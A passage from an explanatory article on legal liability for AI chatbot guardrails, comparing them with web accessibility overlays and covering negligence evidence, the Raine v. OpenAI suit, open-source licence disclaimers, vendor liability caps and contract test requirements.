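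The value of a guardrail as a defense depends on what the plaintiff has to prove. In a negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Evidence that the bank tested its guardrail, read the results and fixed the problems it found would be directly relevant, even if one harmful reply got past. Effort is a weaker defense under accessibility law, because an owner who tried hard still has to remove the barrier. It is also weaker under the part of US discrimination law that covers unjustified effects on a protected group, because a plaintiff doesn't have to show carelessness or intent.

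The overlay cases suggest that a test of the specific fault in dispute would be convincing evidence. Level Access tested the fault Jones described, with the software he used. The bank could do the equivalent by testing the chatbot version that gave the disputed answer, with the same question in several wordings, and submitting a record of when it corrected the fee schedule. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would add some evidence about whether the mistake is likely to happen again, since it covers how a company handles errors, but on its own it would be closer to U.S. Wings's compliance reports.

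A guardrail can also create evidence against the company that runs it. In 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. Their complaint, in *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleges that the company's moderation system flagged hundreds of their son's messages for self-harm but the company did not step in. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued, among other things, that the teenager had bypassed its safeguards in breach of its terms of use.

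The two sides' claims show how the same filter can support either case. The company can present it as a precaution, and the plaintiffs can present its log as proof that the company was warned. An overlay owner rarely faces this problem, because the overlay does not record which customers gave up. The bank should therefore decide before installation who reads the guardrail's most serious flags and how quickly. Switching off the log would be a poor solution, because the bank needs it for testing and may have a legal duty to keep it.

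### What guardrail vendors' terms disclaim

Some of the best-performing guardrails are free, and their users have almost nobody to claim damages from. Alibaba released Qwen3Guard and IBM released Granite Guardian under the Apache License 2.0, a standard license for free software. The license provides the software "as is", without any warranty that it is fit for a particular purpose, and leaves users to judge whether it is appropriate. It also excludes liability for damages except where the law requires it, such as for "deliberate and grossly negligent acts". This exception is similar to the one that allowed the claim against accessiBe to proceed.

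Contracts for paid cloud services commonly contain similar disclaimers and cap liability, often at the fees for the previous 12 months. That is more generous than accessiBe's six months, but the cap is still based on the price of the guardrail rather than the loss the chatbot could cause. A bank that pays $20,000 a year for a filter could recover at most $20,000, whether the filter's failure exposed one customer's card number or 50,000.

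There is a reasonable argument for such caps. A vendor does not control the bank's chatbot, its instructions or the number of people who use it, and unlimited liability for a $20,000 product could bankrupt the vendor or force it to charge every customer far more. The argument is weaker when the vendor already knew about a failure and did not disclose it.

Vendors of security software may also face claims outside the contract. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York refused to dismiss negligence and gross negligence claims against Cloudflare, an internet security and infrastructure company. The plaintiff alleges that Cloudflare did not adequately protect how API keys, the codes that give one program access to another, were issued and managed for the cryptocurrency platform BadgerDAO. The case does not concern AI, and the court has not decided whether the allegations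 are true. Still, Cloudflare's product is closer to a guardrail than an overlay is, because its purpose is to keep attackers out.

In the Parikh case, the customers' contract claim survived because accessiBe had promised a specific result, conformance to WCAG 2.1 at Level AA. Had it promised only to "support" conformance, as it does now, the customers would have found it much harder to show a breach. The more honest advertising is less likely to mislead the next buyer, but it also leaves that buyer with less to enforce.

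A buyer can make up for this by writing a required test result into the contract. The bank could require release 3.2 of the guardrail, at a threshold of 0.8, to catch at least 95 percent of the card numbers in an agreed test set while wrongly blocking no more than 0.5 percent of other replies. The contract would also specify who runs the test, how often, and what happens if the guardrail fails, such as a refund and the right to cancel. For leaks of customer data, the bank could ask for a separate, higher cap on the vendor's liability, which a large customer has some chance of getting. The shop on the $490 plan has to accept the standard terms, so it should assume it will bear nearly all of any loss.
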